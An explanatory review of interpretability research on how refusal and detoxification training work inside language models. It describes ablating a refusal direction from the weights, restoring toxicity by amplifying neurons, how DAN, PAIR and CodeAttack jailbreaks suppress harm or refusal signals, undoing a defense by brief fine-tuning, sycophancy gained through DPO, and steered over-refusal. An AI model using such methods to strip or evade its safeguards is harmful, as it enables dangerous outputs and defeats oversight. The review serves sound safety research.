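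Newer models vary in whether translating a harmful request makes them more likely to answer it. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built variants of the HarmBench requests in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests and to 13.7% of the translated variants, while Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed below 1% on both. Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). These figures describe finished models, so a low rate in translation may reflect either transfer from English or safety training in many languages.

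Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, trained chat models to imitate safe answers while updating only weights linked to refusal. Training on English data alone lowered Gemma-2-9B's average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, from 12.3% to 3.9%. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 23.4% after English-only training, compared with 8.3% when the data included translations.

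The researchers also trained Gemma on several languages while leaving one out, and repeated this with five different languages left out. Average attack success in the left-out language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. It fell from 10.2% to 1.9% for Korean and from 13.0% to 7.3% for Bengali. Refusal can therefore carry over to an unseen language without any penalty on harmful answers, at least in a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

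### A shared refusal switch that some languages rarely trigger

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found with English prompts also works in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and removed the English direction from several chat models. The models then complied with harmful requests much more often in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, and the directions were roughly parallel.

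Yet the same models refused harmful requests much less often in some languages. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues point out that harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in the activations outside English, so a harmful request was less likely to trigger a refusal.

The refusal direction also works less consistently in some low-resource languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Belarusian behaved much like English. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model already complied with about 90% of harmful requests. Directions computed from those two languages didn't reliably remove refusal, even in the same language, perhaps because there was so little refusal to begin with.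 But adding the English direction cut compliance to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, so that direction partly works in both languages even though harmful requests rarely trigger it.

A model may represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three chat models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. A direction computed from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, but harmful prompts scored lower along it there.

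Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. A bomb-making request might score 7 in English and 4 in Swahili, while a harmless Swahili request scores 1. The two Swahili requests are easy to tell apart by score, but the model answers both because neither scores above 5.

When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the activations, many of the missing refusals returned. But low scores don't explain every failure. The researchers also built a classifier to decide when to add the direction. It had correctly flagged about two-thirds of the harmful requests that Qwen still didn't refuse, so adding the direction wasn't enough for those requests.

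These results fit the refusal-switch account better than concept-level suppression. If training had made harmful answers unlikely in every language, models would rarely give them even when a request failed to trigger the refusal switch.

Work on individual neurons also suggests that models use some of the same neurons to refuse in different languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identified small groups of neurons that support refusal in both English and another language. Switching them off raised Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on MultiJail outside English from 22.1% to 34.0%, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 23.1%. These neurons support refusal, whereas the ones in mGPT promote toxic words. Safety can therefore carry over between languages because training suppresses neurons that promote toxic text, or because the model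 uses the same neurons to refuse in different languages.

### Toxic wording and harmful assistance

The studies of toxicity training and refusal training tested different languages, so they don't establish that only toxicity training carries over to other languages. Li and colleagues included no low-resource languages, because Perspective API doesn't support them. Refusal also holds up fairly well in better-resourced languages. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B complied with fewer than 8% of harmful requests in 12 of the 13 languages other than English, all but Yoruba. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that detoxification methods developed for English often work less well in low-resource languages.

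The tasks differ too. A base model continuing a hateful sentence can avoid toxicity by changing the subject, and toxic words in about 40% of the DPO experiment's prompts gave the model an obvious cue. A chat model has to recognize that a request is harmful, sometimes from polite, ordinary language, and then decline.

The concepts also differ, since toxicity depends largely on how a text is worded and harmful assistance depends on what the text enables someone to do. An accurate recipe for a poison can be politely worded, and a history book that quotes a slur may get a high toxicity score without helping anyone cause harm.

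Insults and sexual terms have close equivalents in many languages, so turning down a few neurons that promote them can reduce their use across those languages. The poison recipe may consist mostly of words such as "mix", "heat" and "filter", which also appear in soup recipes. To suppress it in another language without also suppressing soup recipes, a model has to represent what the steps produce together. Detoxification across 17 languages doesn't show that DPO can teach a model to do that.

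## What changes inside a model when preference training makes it less toxic?

DPO can make a model much less toxic while hardly changing its weights. The neurons that promote insults and swear words remain after training, and a small edit can restore the toxic output. Early studies attributed the drop in toxicity to a few of these neurons becoming less active, but later studies found small shifts across the whole network. On average, the shifts move the model away from an internal direction linked to toxicity. It is less clear whether that direction represents toxic meaning or mostly swear words.

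### How a neuron makes text more toxic

At each token position, a model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. An MLP layer adds the value vectors of its neurons, each multiplied by an activation that depends on the neuron's key vector. Neuron $i$, with value vector $v_i$ and activation $m_i$, raises the raw score of a token with final-layer vector $u$ by $m_i\,(u \cdot v_i)$, ignoring the effects of later layers. Researchers can therefore list the tokens each neuron promotes. For example, one neuron in GPT-2 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

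A toxicity probe summarizes the same information in one number. If $w$ is the probe's vector, scaled to length one, the neuron's contribution to toxicity is

$$c_i = m_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$$

In many modern networks, a neuron can have a small negative activation when nothing triggers it. Both factors in $c_i$ can therefore be positive or negative, so training can lower a neuron's contribution in four ways. The numbers below are invented.

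| Value vector's component along the toxicity direction | Activation before and after DPO | Contribution before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (+2) | 0.50, then 0.40 | 1.00, then 0.80 |
| Toxic (+2) | −0.10, then −0.15 | −0.20, then −0.30 |
| Anti-toxic (−2) | 0.50, then 0.60 | −1.00, then −1.20 |
| Anti-toxic (−2) | −0.10, then −0.05 | 0.20, then 0.10 |

### Toxic neurons that stay in the weights

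*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of how DPO reduces toxicity. The researchers studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They trained a probe on comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, then picked the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction.

To test whether such vectors affect toxicity, the researchers subtracted one from the last layer's activations while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out extreme toxicity. The average toxicity score, on a scale from zero to one, fell from 0.453 to 0.305. Training the model with DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences lowered the score more, to 0.208.

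DPO barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. But the toxic neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues attribute this to tiny changes in many earlier weights, which add up to an offset that moves the running vector out of the region where the toxic neurons' keys respond. The neurons would still promote the same words if they were activated.

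The researchers then made the trained model toxic again. They took the seven neurons closest to the probe's direction and multiplied their key vectors by ten, so the neurons responded far more strongly to the same input. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed.

This shows that the trained model could still write toxic text. It is weaker evidence that DPO worked by quieting those seven neurons, because amplifying them might also have made the original GPT-2 more toxic, and the comparison didn't include that test.

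### Small shifts across the network

Yang and colleagues measured how much of DPO's effect comes from toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. Using activation patching, they set selected neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO, left everything else unchanged, and measured toxicity.

Patching the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. So these neurons explain only part of the effect even in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues studied, and very little of it in two of the larger models.

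The value vectors before and after training again had a similarity of 0.99, but activations shifted slightly throughout the network. In Llama, 53% of the neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO and 47% contributed more. The overall reduction in toxicity is therefore a large total decrease minus a large total increase.

Yang and colleagues took the neurons whose contributions to toxicity fell after DPO and sorted them into the four groups shown in the table of invented numbers. In Llama, the groups were nearly equal in size and together held about 239,000 neurons. Patching only the toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations, the kind Lee and colleagues described, reproduced about 3% of DPO's effect. Patching all four groups reproduced 85% of it in Llama, 94% in Gemma, and more than 100% in GPT-2 and Mistral. Patching can have a larger effect than DPO because it leaves out the neurons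 whose contributions to toxicity rose.

The researchers also devised an edit that doesn't require DPO. It ranks neurons by how closely their value vectors align with the toxicity direction and selects the top 55%. It then raises or lowers each selected activation by 1%, whichever reduces the neuron's contribution to toxicity. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity is for Wikipedia text, and word overlap measures how closely the model's continuations match the real ones.

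| Change to the original model | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 7.0 | 0.225 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 14.7 | 0.221 |
| Subtracting the probe's direction | 0.335 | 15.2 | 0.187 |
| Patching 256 toxic neurons | 0.488 | 7.0 | 0.225 |
| Patching all four groups | 0.278 | 7.0 | 0.207 |
| Changing 55% of neurons by 1% | 0.241 | 7.1 | 0.196 |

The edit matched DPO in Llama and reduced toxicity more than DPO in the other three models. In Mistral, it lowered the toxicity score to 0.125, compared with 0.191 for DPO. Its drawback was that it also reduced word overlap more than DPO did.

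### Toxic meaning or swear words?

The four groups seem to support concept-level suppression, meaning that DPO may have weakened a general representation of toxicity. In all four models, neurons that push toward toxicity became less active, and neurons that push away from it became more active.

But the pattern follows from how the researchers chose the groups. Because the value vectors barely changed, the drop in a neuron's contribution is approximately

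$$c_i^{\text{before}} - c_i^{\text{after}} \approx (m_i^{\text{before}} - m_i^{\text{after}})\,(v_i \cdot w)$$

The groups contain only neurons for which this drop is positive, so those with toxic value vectors must have become less active and those with anti-toxic value vectors must have become more active. Random shifts sorted in the same way would show the same pattern.

Across all of Llama's neurons, the correlation between activation shift and alignment with the toxicity direction was 0.001, and it was no higher than 0.004 in the other models. Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random. But 53% of Llama's roughly 459,000 neurons moved away from toxicity, and that slight imbalance can add up across them.

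A placebo would help show how much of the shift in activations is related to toxicity. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses one in a study of sycophancy. Alongside real DPO, it trains models on the same prompts with the preferred and rejected answers shuffled at random. These placebo models get as many updates but have no consistent preference to learn. In the toxicity experiments, the same control would show how far activations drift under any DPO training.

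The 1% edit avoids the selection problem because it uses no information from the DPO-trained model. It shows that small changes along the toxicity direction are enough to reduce toxic text, but DPO may have reduced it in another way.

The training data also made a change along the toxicity direction more likely, at least in GPT-2. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic continuations by steering GPT-2 with their own toxicity probe, and Yang and colleagues trained on the same pairs. Training GPT-2 to avoid text it wrote while steered toward toxicity could be expected to move it in the opposite direction.

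Even if DPO acts through the direction, the direction may mostly represent vocabulary. In three of the four models, the tokens closest to the probe were mainly swear words and sexual insults; Llama's also included unrelated word fragments. The prompts came from a set designed to elicit extreme toxicity, where high toxicity scores often come from swearing.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the probe with a vector built from ten words. They averaged the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) of five swear words and subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". Using this vector to adjust 60% of the neurons lowered Llama's toxicity score to 0.258, close to DPO's 0.241. In Gemma and Mistral, it lowered toxicity more than DPO did. So a vector that contrasts swear words with friendly words is enough to roughly match DPO's effect on this test.

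The mathematics of DPO also suggests that it would produce such a vector. When the two answers are single tokens, as in the experiment with "No" and "Never", DPO pushes the final activation along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the rejected tokens are often swear words, the average push points from swear words toward ordinary words. This is close to Yang and colleagues' ten-word vector with the sign reversed. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this relation to describe DPO as a kind of steering, but notes that for whole answers it holds exactly only where the two texts first diverge, and that it doesn't guarantee a common direction when the words vary from pair to pair. Swear words may share a direction because their vectors are similar. That similarity partly reflects meaning, so training could also suppress swear words that never appeared in the training data.

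A few continuations published by Lee and colleagues show how suppressing swear words can differ from suppressing harm. Given the prompt "Holy", the original GPT-2 added a swear word and then wrote about being glad to have got a book. The model trained with DPO wrote "cow" and praised the book. The original text insulted nobody, so DPO removed only a swear word. After "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the trained model wrote "it" where the original model wrote a swear word, which leaves the insult intact.

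But when given "You are such a piece of", which the original model had completed with a profane insult, the trained model produced "work", followed by a statement about being a fan of the person's work. The meaning changed as well as the word, though the change in meaning may simply follow from the word "work". These examples don't show whether training suppresses the concept of harm or surface patterns in text. A better test would use polite insults and friendly swearing.

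The toxic neurons cover more than swearing, since some promote words such as "coward" and "disgrace", but they may cover several separate topics rather than one concept. When Yang and colleagues broke down GPT-2's 128 most toxic-aligned value vectors, the three main directions corresponded to curse words, milder insults and sexual terms. After DPO, 74.3% of the model's neurons contributed less along at least one of these directions and more along another. If DPO had turned down a single concept of toxicity, contributions along all three should mostly have fallen together.

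### What preference training changes beyond toxicity

Studies of other traits support both accounts. In work on general helpfulness, style seems to matter most. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma-2 models and trained a small add-on to adjust their internal features. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into parts that are easier to interpret. An automated system labeled some features as style, such as list formatting and punctuation, and others as alignment concepts, such as honesty and safety.

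The researchers then disabled one category of adjustments at a time. In the smaller model, the training loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the style adjustments, but only to 2.63 without the alignment adjustments. In the larger model, it rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style adjustments and to 2.67 without the alignment adjustments. The add-on had lowered the loss mainly by changing how answers were presented, which fits the answer-style account. However, Ferrao and colleagues used general preference data and SimPO, a relative of DPO. Training on harmful answers might rely more on safety features.

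The effect of preference training also depends on how the two answers in a pair differ. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured gradients in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. More than 90% of the gradient entries were near zero under DPO, compared with 4% to 20% under SFT. The paper attributes this to tokens that both answers share, particularly near the beginning, whose effects cancel. If toxic and non-toxic answers differ mainly in swearing, DPO has little else to learn from.

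Training that targets only vocabulary can also cause movement along a broad, concept-like direction inside a model. *The Value Axis* (2026) links one such direction to whether a model is on the right track. The researchers used DPO to train 50 models, each to prefer a single word. In 44 of them, that word ranked highest along the direction more often than before training, and the average increase across all 50 was 15.2 percentage points. Steering the word in the user's prompt along this direction didn't make the models choose it more often, so the direction may have reflected the preference without controlling it.

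Research on sycophancy offers better evidence that DPO can change a general trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that DPO can make a model more sycophantic even when the preference data looks neutral. The trait comes from the models that generated the answers, and the paper recommends taking preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. Obvious wording doesn't explain the transfer, but the answers may differ in subtle patterns. The study covers models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measures sycophancy only on factual multiple-choice questions.

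*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) intervened during training. Ordinary DPO made OLMo-3-7B more sycophantic. When the researchers limited how much the training could rely on an internal sycophancy direction, the model still learned the preferences without becoming more sycophantic. This is more direct evidence than anything in the toxicity studies, because blocking the direction changed what the model learned. The equivalent test for toxicity would be to block the toxicity direction during DPO and see whether the model still stopped writing toxic text.

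Safety training may also build new structure inside the model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their chat versions. The direction that separates true from false statements stayed much the same, but the refusal direction changed. Removing the chat version's own refusal direction cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the direction computed from the base model left them at 95%.

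DPO may not be responsible for that change. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, calculated how imitating the first token of refusals shifts the activations of a small OLMo 2 model. The shifts partly lined up with the model's refusal direction, which suggests that refusal imitation helped create it. Labunets links having one dominant refusal direction to repetitive openings in the training data. If every refusal starts with the same token, each example pushes the final activations toward that token's vector. In the experiments, more varied openings spread the updates over more directions and made refusal harder to remove. A refusal direction can therefore work across many topics partly because the refusals in the training data began the same way.

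*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) compared four models before and after preference training. It measured how the models' internal directions turn from one layer to the next. Training changed this measure by 1.74 for normative concepts, such as justice, and by 1.47 for factual ones, but the largest change was for "war", which the benchmark classes as factual. The comparison is descriptive, so it can't show whether these changes affect the models' answers.

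### Suppressing is not erasing

Suppressing a kind of text makes the model unlikely to produce it in ordinary use. Erasing it would remove what the model needs to produce it, so relearning it would take about as much training as learning it the first time. DPO suppressed toxicity in GPT-2 by that standard, since amplifying seven neurons brought it back without retraining.

DPO does little to make a model erase what it has learned. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers, and a pair has less effect on training once the model ranks it correctly. A small offset that reduces the activation of toxic neurons lowers the loss without rebuilding the network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the pressure to stay close to the reference model also keeps the changes small and widely spread.

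Probes can still detect toxicity inside a model after preference training has made its replies less toxic, though perhaps less reliably. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained the base version of Gemma-3-1B with DPO, using a text classifier to choose the preferred answers. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%. They then trained new probes on the resulting model and measured their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a toxic reply above a harmless one. The AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.96 after ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments. Guessing would give 0.5.

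DPO may therefore have altered how the model represents toxicity, as well as making toxic text less likely. But the DPO model also wrote fewer toxic replies, so a new probe had fewer to learn from. When Wehner and Fritz used ten internal probes to choose the preferred answers, the AUC of new probes stayed at 0.99, although toxicity fell to 15%. They ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy.

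Traces of earlier training can also survive safety training. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models of three sizes on 1,000 harmful answers and then on 1,000 safe ones. Other copies received only the safe answers. Both versions had attack success rates near zero after the safe training. The researchers translated the models' intermediate activations into words and counted those that named harmful goals or methods relevant to the request. The models first trained on harmful answers generally had higher counts, and they became harmful faster when trained on harmful answers again.

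The difference in word counts was small, averaging at most about 0.1 extra words per list of 20 for any model size. The safety training was also SFT, not DPO. Still, the result shows that models with nearly identical behavior can differ in how easily harmful behavior returns.

Suppression without erasure is compatible with both explanations of safety training, because under either one a model can keep its representation of harm and everything it knows about harmful subjects. Concept-level suppression changes how that representation affects the model's answers, while surface-level suppression makes certain words and openings unlikely. In both cases, someone who reverses the change can get the harmful text back. A surviving representation of harm doesn't count against the concept-level explanation, because a model has to recognize harm to avoid it in new situations.

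## What can probes reveal about harmfulness inside a model?

Probes suggest that many chat models represent whether a request is harmful, partly separately from whether they refuse it. Concept-level suppression requires such a representation, but finding one doesn't show that safety training uses it. A direction that seems to encode harmfulness may also reflect incidental details, such as the last word of a request.

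### From average activations to a direction

The usual direction is $r = \mu - \nu$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation over harmful requests and $\nu$ is the mean over harmless ones. A new request with activation $h$ has the score $r \cdot h$.

Suppose activations had only two entries, one for harm and one for a full stop at the end of the request. The harmful requests in the sample are mostly commands, and their activations average (3, 4). The harmless ones are mostly questions, and their activations average (1, 0). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 4).

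| Request | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | (3, 4) | 22 |
| Harmless question | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Harmful question | (3, 0) | 6 |
| Harmless command | (1, 4) | 18 |

The direction separates the first two rows and would score very well in a test on similar requests. But the harmless command scores three times as high as the harmful question, because the direction mostly measures punctuation. This kind of mistake is hard to spot in real activations, which have thousands of unlabeled entries. Researchers can look for it by testing requests in which harmfulness and surface features like punctuation don't occur together, or by changing the activations along the direction and seeing what the model does.

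### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer, for each token of the fixed chat-template text that marks the end of the user's turn. They then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal without otherwise changing the model much.

Ablating this direction at every layer and position made 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, comply with many harmful requests they had refused. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

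The researchers also built the ablation into the weights. For each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, they computed

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

so that the model could no longer write anything along the direction. The edited Llama-3-70B scored 79.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before. Refusal didn't always disappear, however. The edited Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its default instructions, but to only 22.6% with them.

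The yoga reply shows why the direction is hard to interpret. Adding it may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal and the model then made up a reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" could represent harm or danger.

Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* identifies several independent directions, as well as "concept cones", multi-dimensional sets of directions that also control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* traces different types of refusal to a shared core of internal features, plus features specific to each type that affect the style of the refusal.

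In models that reason before answering, refusal also depends on the written reasoning. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. It complied with 39% of the requests when the researchers kept its original reasoning, 70% when they removed the reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under steering. With the new reasoning but no steering, it complied with 48%.

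### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They had noticed that removing the template text after a request could make a model stop refusing it. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms when the model reaches that text, after it has processed the request.

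The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. To tell harmfulness and refusal apart, they used harmful requests the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the template they were closer to those for other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests were likewise closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. The activations therefore seemed to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template.

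The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar value of 0.16 for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, even though the harm direction clearly separated harmful from harmless requests. But a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that two directions work independently. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* shows that even directions at right angles can affect each other when researchers intervene on them.

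Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates couldn't show what each direction did. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a "reply inversion" test. They described a user's request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In this test, the word that usually begins a compliant answer means that the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

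| The user wants to | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal direction added | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Harmfulness direction reversed | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal direction added | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about whether the request was harmful. A push toward the word "Certainly" doesn't explain this, because the same direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests. The refusal direction made the model answer "No" even for the bomb request, where "No" means the request is harmless, so it seems to promote words of refusal regardless of their meaning in context.

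One reader objected that the researchers measured the "refusal rate" in two different ways. In the ordinary steering experiments, they counted replies with phrases such as "Sorry", but in the inversion test they counted "No" answers. A model that answers "No" has still answered the question, so the test might undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal.

The researchers confirmed that the rate counted "No" answers and said that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. They agreed that it may work shallowly, by eliciting words associated with refusal, and that it is still unknown whether models represent declining to answer as a concept. They expected that removing the forced choice would produce a mixture of real refusals and answers like "No". The objection affects what the refusal direction means, but not the finding that the harmfulness direction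 changed the answer about the cake.

### Harm may vary more than refusal

On the concept-level account, safety training transfers broadly because theft, bomb-making and other harms have something in common inside the model. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can differ between types of risk, while the refusal direction is more uniform. This counts against the concept-level account because it suggests that the categories share refusal rather than a concept of harm.

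Suppose the theft and bomb directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3 for harmfulness and 0.9 for refusal. If training shifts activations by 10 units along one of the theft directions, they also shift along the matching bomb direction, by 3 units for harmfulness or 9 for refusal. Training on theft would then affect how the model responds to bomb-making requests mostly through refusal, even if the model represents both harms well.

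The researchers suggest a similar explanation for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to accept unsafe requests in one area becomes unsafe in many others. The training may weaken a refusal mechanism that those areas share.

Other evidence suggests that different harms have something in common. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for 55 types of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The resulting directions lay mostly within a "strikingly low-rank" subspace, meaning that a few underlying directions account for most of them. This makes a shared concept of harm more plausible but doesn't establish one, because two directions in the same plane can still be at right angles. If the probes' training examples shared a format, that could also explain some of the overlap.

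A decision to refuse at the end of the prompt also can't explain all the effects of penalties. Zhang and colleagues' NPO-trained models gave no harmful answers even when an attacker wrote the start of the answer, so some suppression must also have acted after the answer began.

### How jailbreaks separate the two directions

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, a jailbreak could suppress one and leave the other active. Arditi and colleagues showed that an automatically generated string of characters suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model, while a random string of the same length did not. *HARC* later measured both the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B during three kinds of successful jailbreak.

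| Jailbreak | What it does | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN fits the refusal-switch account, in which the model represents the harm but doesn't refuse. PAIR is harder to explain, because the model complied even though the refusal direction was active, at least at the layer shown.

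The researchers also measured activations over the first 32 tokens of the answers. The harmfulness signal returned strongly for DAN and PAIR, but only moderately for CodeAttack. They conclude that models recognize harmful content as they write it. But they computed the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with answers to safe prompts, so it may also reflect the subject of the text.

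The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In Llama, they were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers might conclude that the two were the same.

HARC is a training method that tries to make both directions active whenever a request is harmful. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the request, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the end of the template. For a harmful request, the coupling loss is

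$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

The loss pushes each cosine up until it reaches the margin $m$. For harmless requests, a matching loss pushes both cosines down to zero, and similar terms apply to the activations during the answer. This trains the two directions to respond to the same examples, in the hope that they will also respond together on new ones, though the formula doesn't connect them explicitly.

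The method also trains the model to imitate refusals and keeps its predictions on harmless conversations close to the original model's. The table shows average success rates for four jailbreaks and refusal rates on XSTest's safe prompts, in percent.

| Training | Llama, attacks | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen, attacks | Qwen, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| SFT | 15.7 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
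| DPO | 6.7 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 16.5 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 5.7 |

With the same training data, HARC beat SFT on both measures. But SFT used only the imitation loss, so the term that kept HARC close to the original model may explain some of the difference, especially in over-refusal.

HARC reduced CodeAttack's success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0% against Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% against Qwen. The researchers explain that coupling can strengthen a harm signal but can't create one, and CodeAttack prompts produced almost none. DPO, which used different data, lowered the attack's success rate against Llama to 15.7%. DPO may therefore have worked through something other than the harmfulness signal in the prompt.

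HARC was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break it.

### Why a readable concept may not be the one training used

A probe reads information from the activations, whereas training can change how strongly later parts of the model respond to that information. Suppose the raw score of a harmful next token is

$$z = a\,c + b\,s$$

where $c$ measures harm, $s$ measures resemblance to the wording of the training answers, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. In the penalized examples, $c$ and $s$ are both 1. Training can lower the score by 5 by reducing either $a$ or $b$ by 5, and the results on those examples are identical.

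For a new harm in new wording, $c$ is 1 and $s$ is 0. The score falls by 5 if training reduced $a$ (concept-level suppression) and stays the same if training reduced $b$ (surface-level suppression). A probe that reads $c$ gives the same result in both cases as it did before training.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. A probe's reading can therefore stay much the same even when behavior changes greatly. Their classifier, Latent Guard, relies on this stable signal. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content.

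Steering a finished model along a direction provides stronger evidence than a probe, because it shows that later layers respond to that direction. But the response may have existed before the penalty was applied, or may come from training the model to imitate refusals in the same run. To attribute the response to the penalty, researchers would need to repeat the steering on the model from before the penalty.

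### What else a harmfulness direction may measure

Zhao and colleagues measure harmfulness from activations at the last token of the request, which also carry information about the token itself. A request that ends in "bomb" may therefore score differently from one that ends in "cake", regardless of what the user wants to know.

This possibility weakens the clustering evidence more than it weakens the reply inversion test, because a direction that encoded only the last token would be unlikely to change the model's answer about whether a cake could cause harm.

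WildGuard shows how a classifier can learn the wrong cue from its labels. Its training data labels every refusal of a harmful request as harmless. In one test in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, adding at least one of three refusal sentences to the start of harmful answers changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of them. Three control sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris", did so for 0.7%. For two classifiers trained on more varied safe answers, the refusal sentences changed the verdict for about 5%.

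A harmfulness probe can make the same kind of mistake. If the model refused every harmful request in the probe's training data and accepted every harmless one, the probe could score well by detecting refusal rather than harmfulness. This is why the mismatched cases in Zhao and colleagues' study are so useful.

A probe may also learn a pattern that the model doesn't use. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe trained on 600 requests can usually fit even random labels perfectly. Its accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the model represents harmfulness. Accuracy on new requests is more informative, but a probe can still do well by memorizing which words go with which label.

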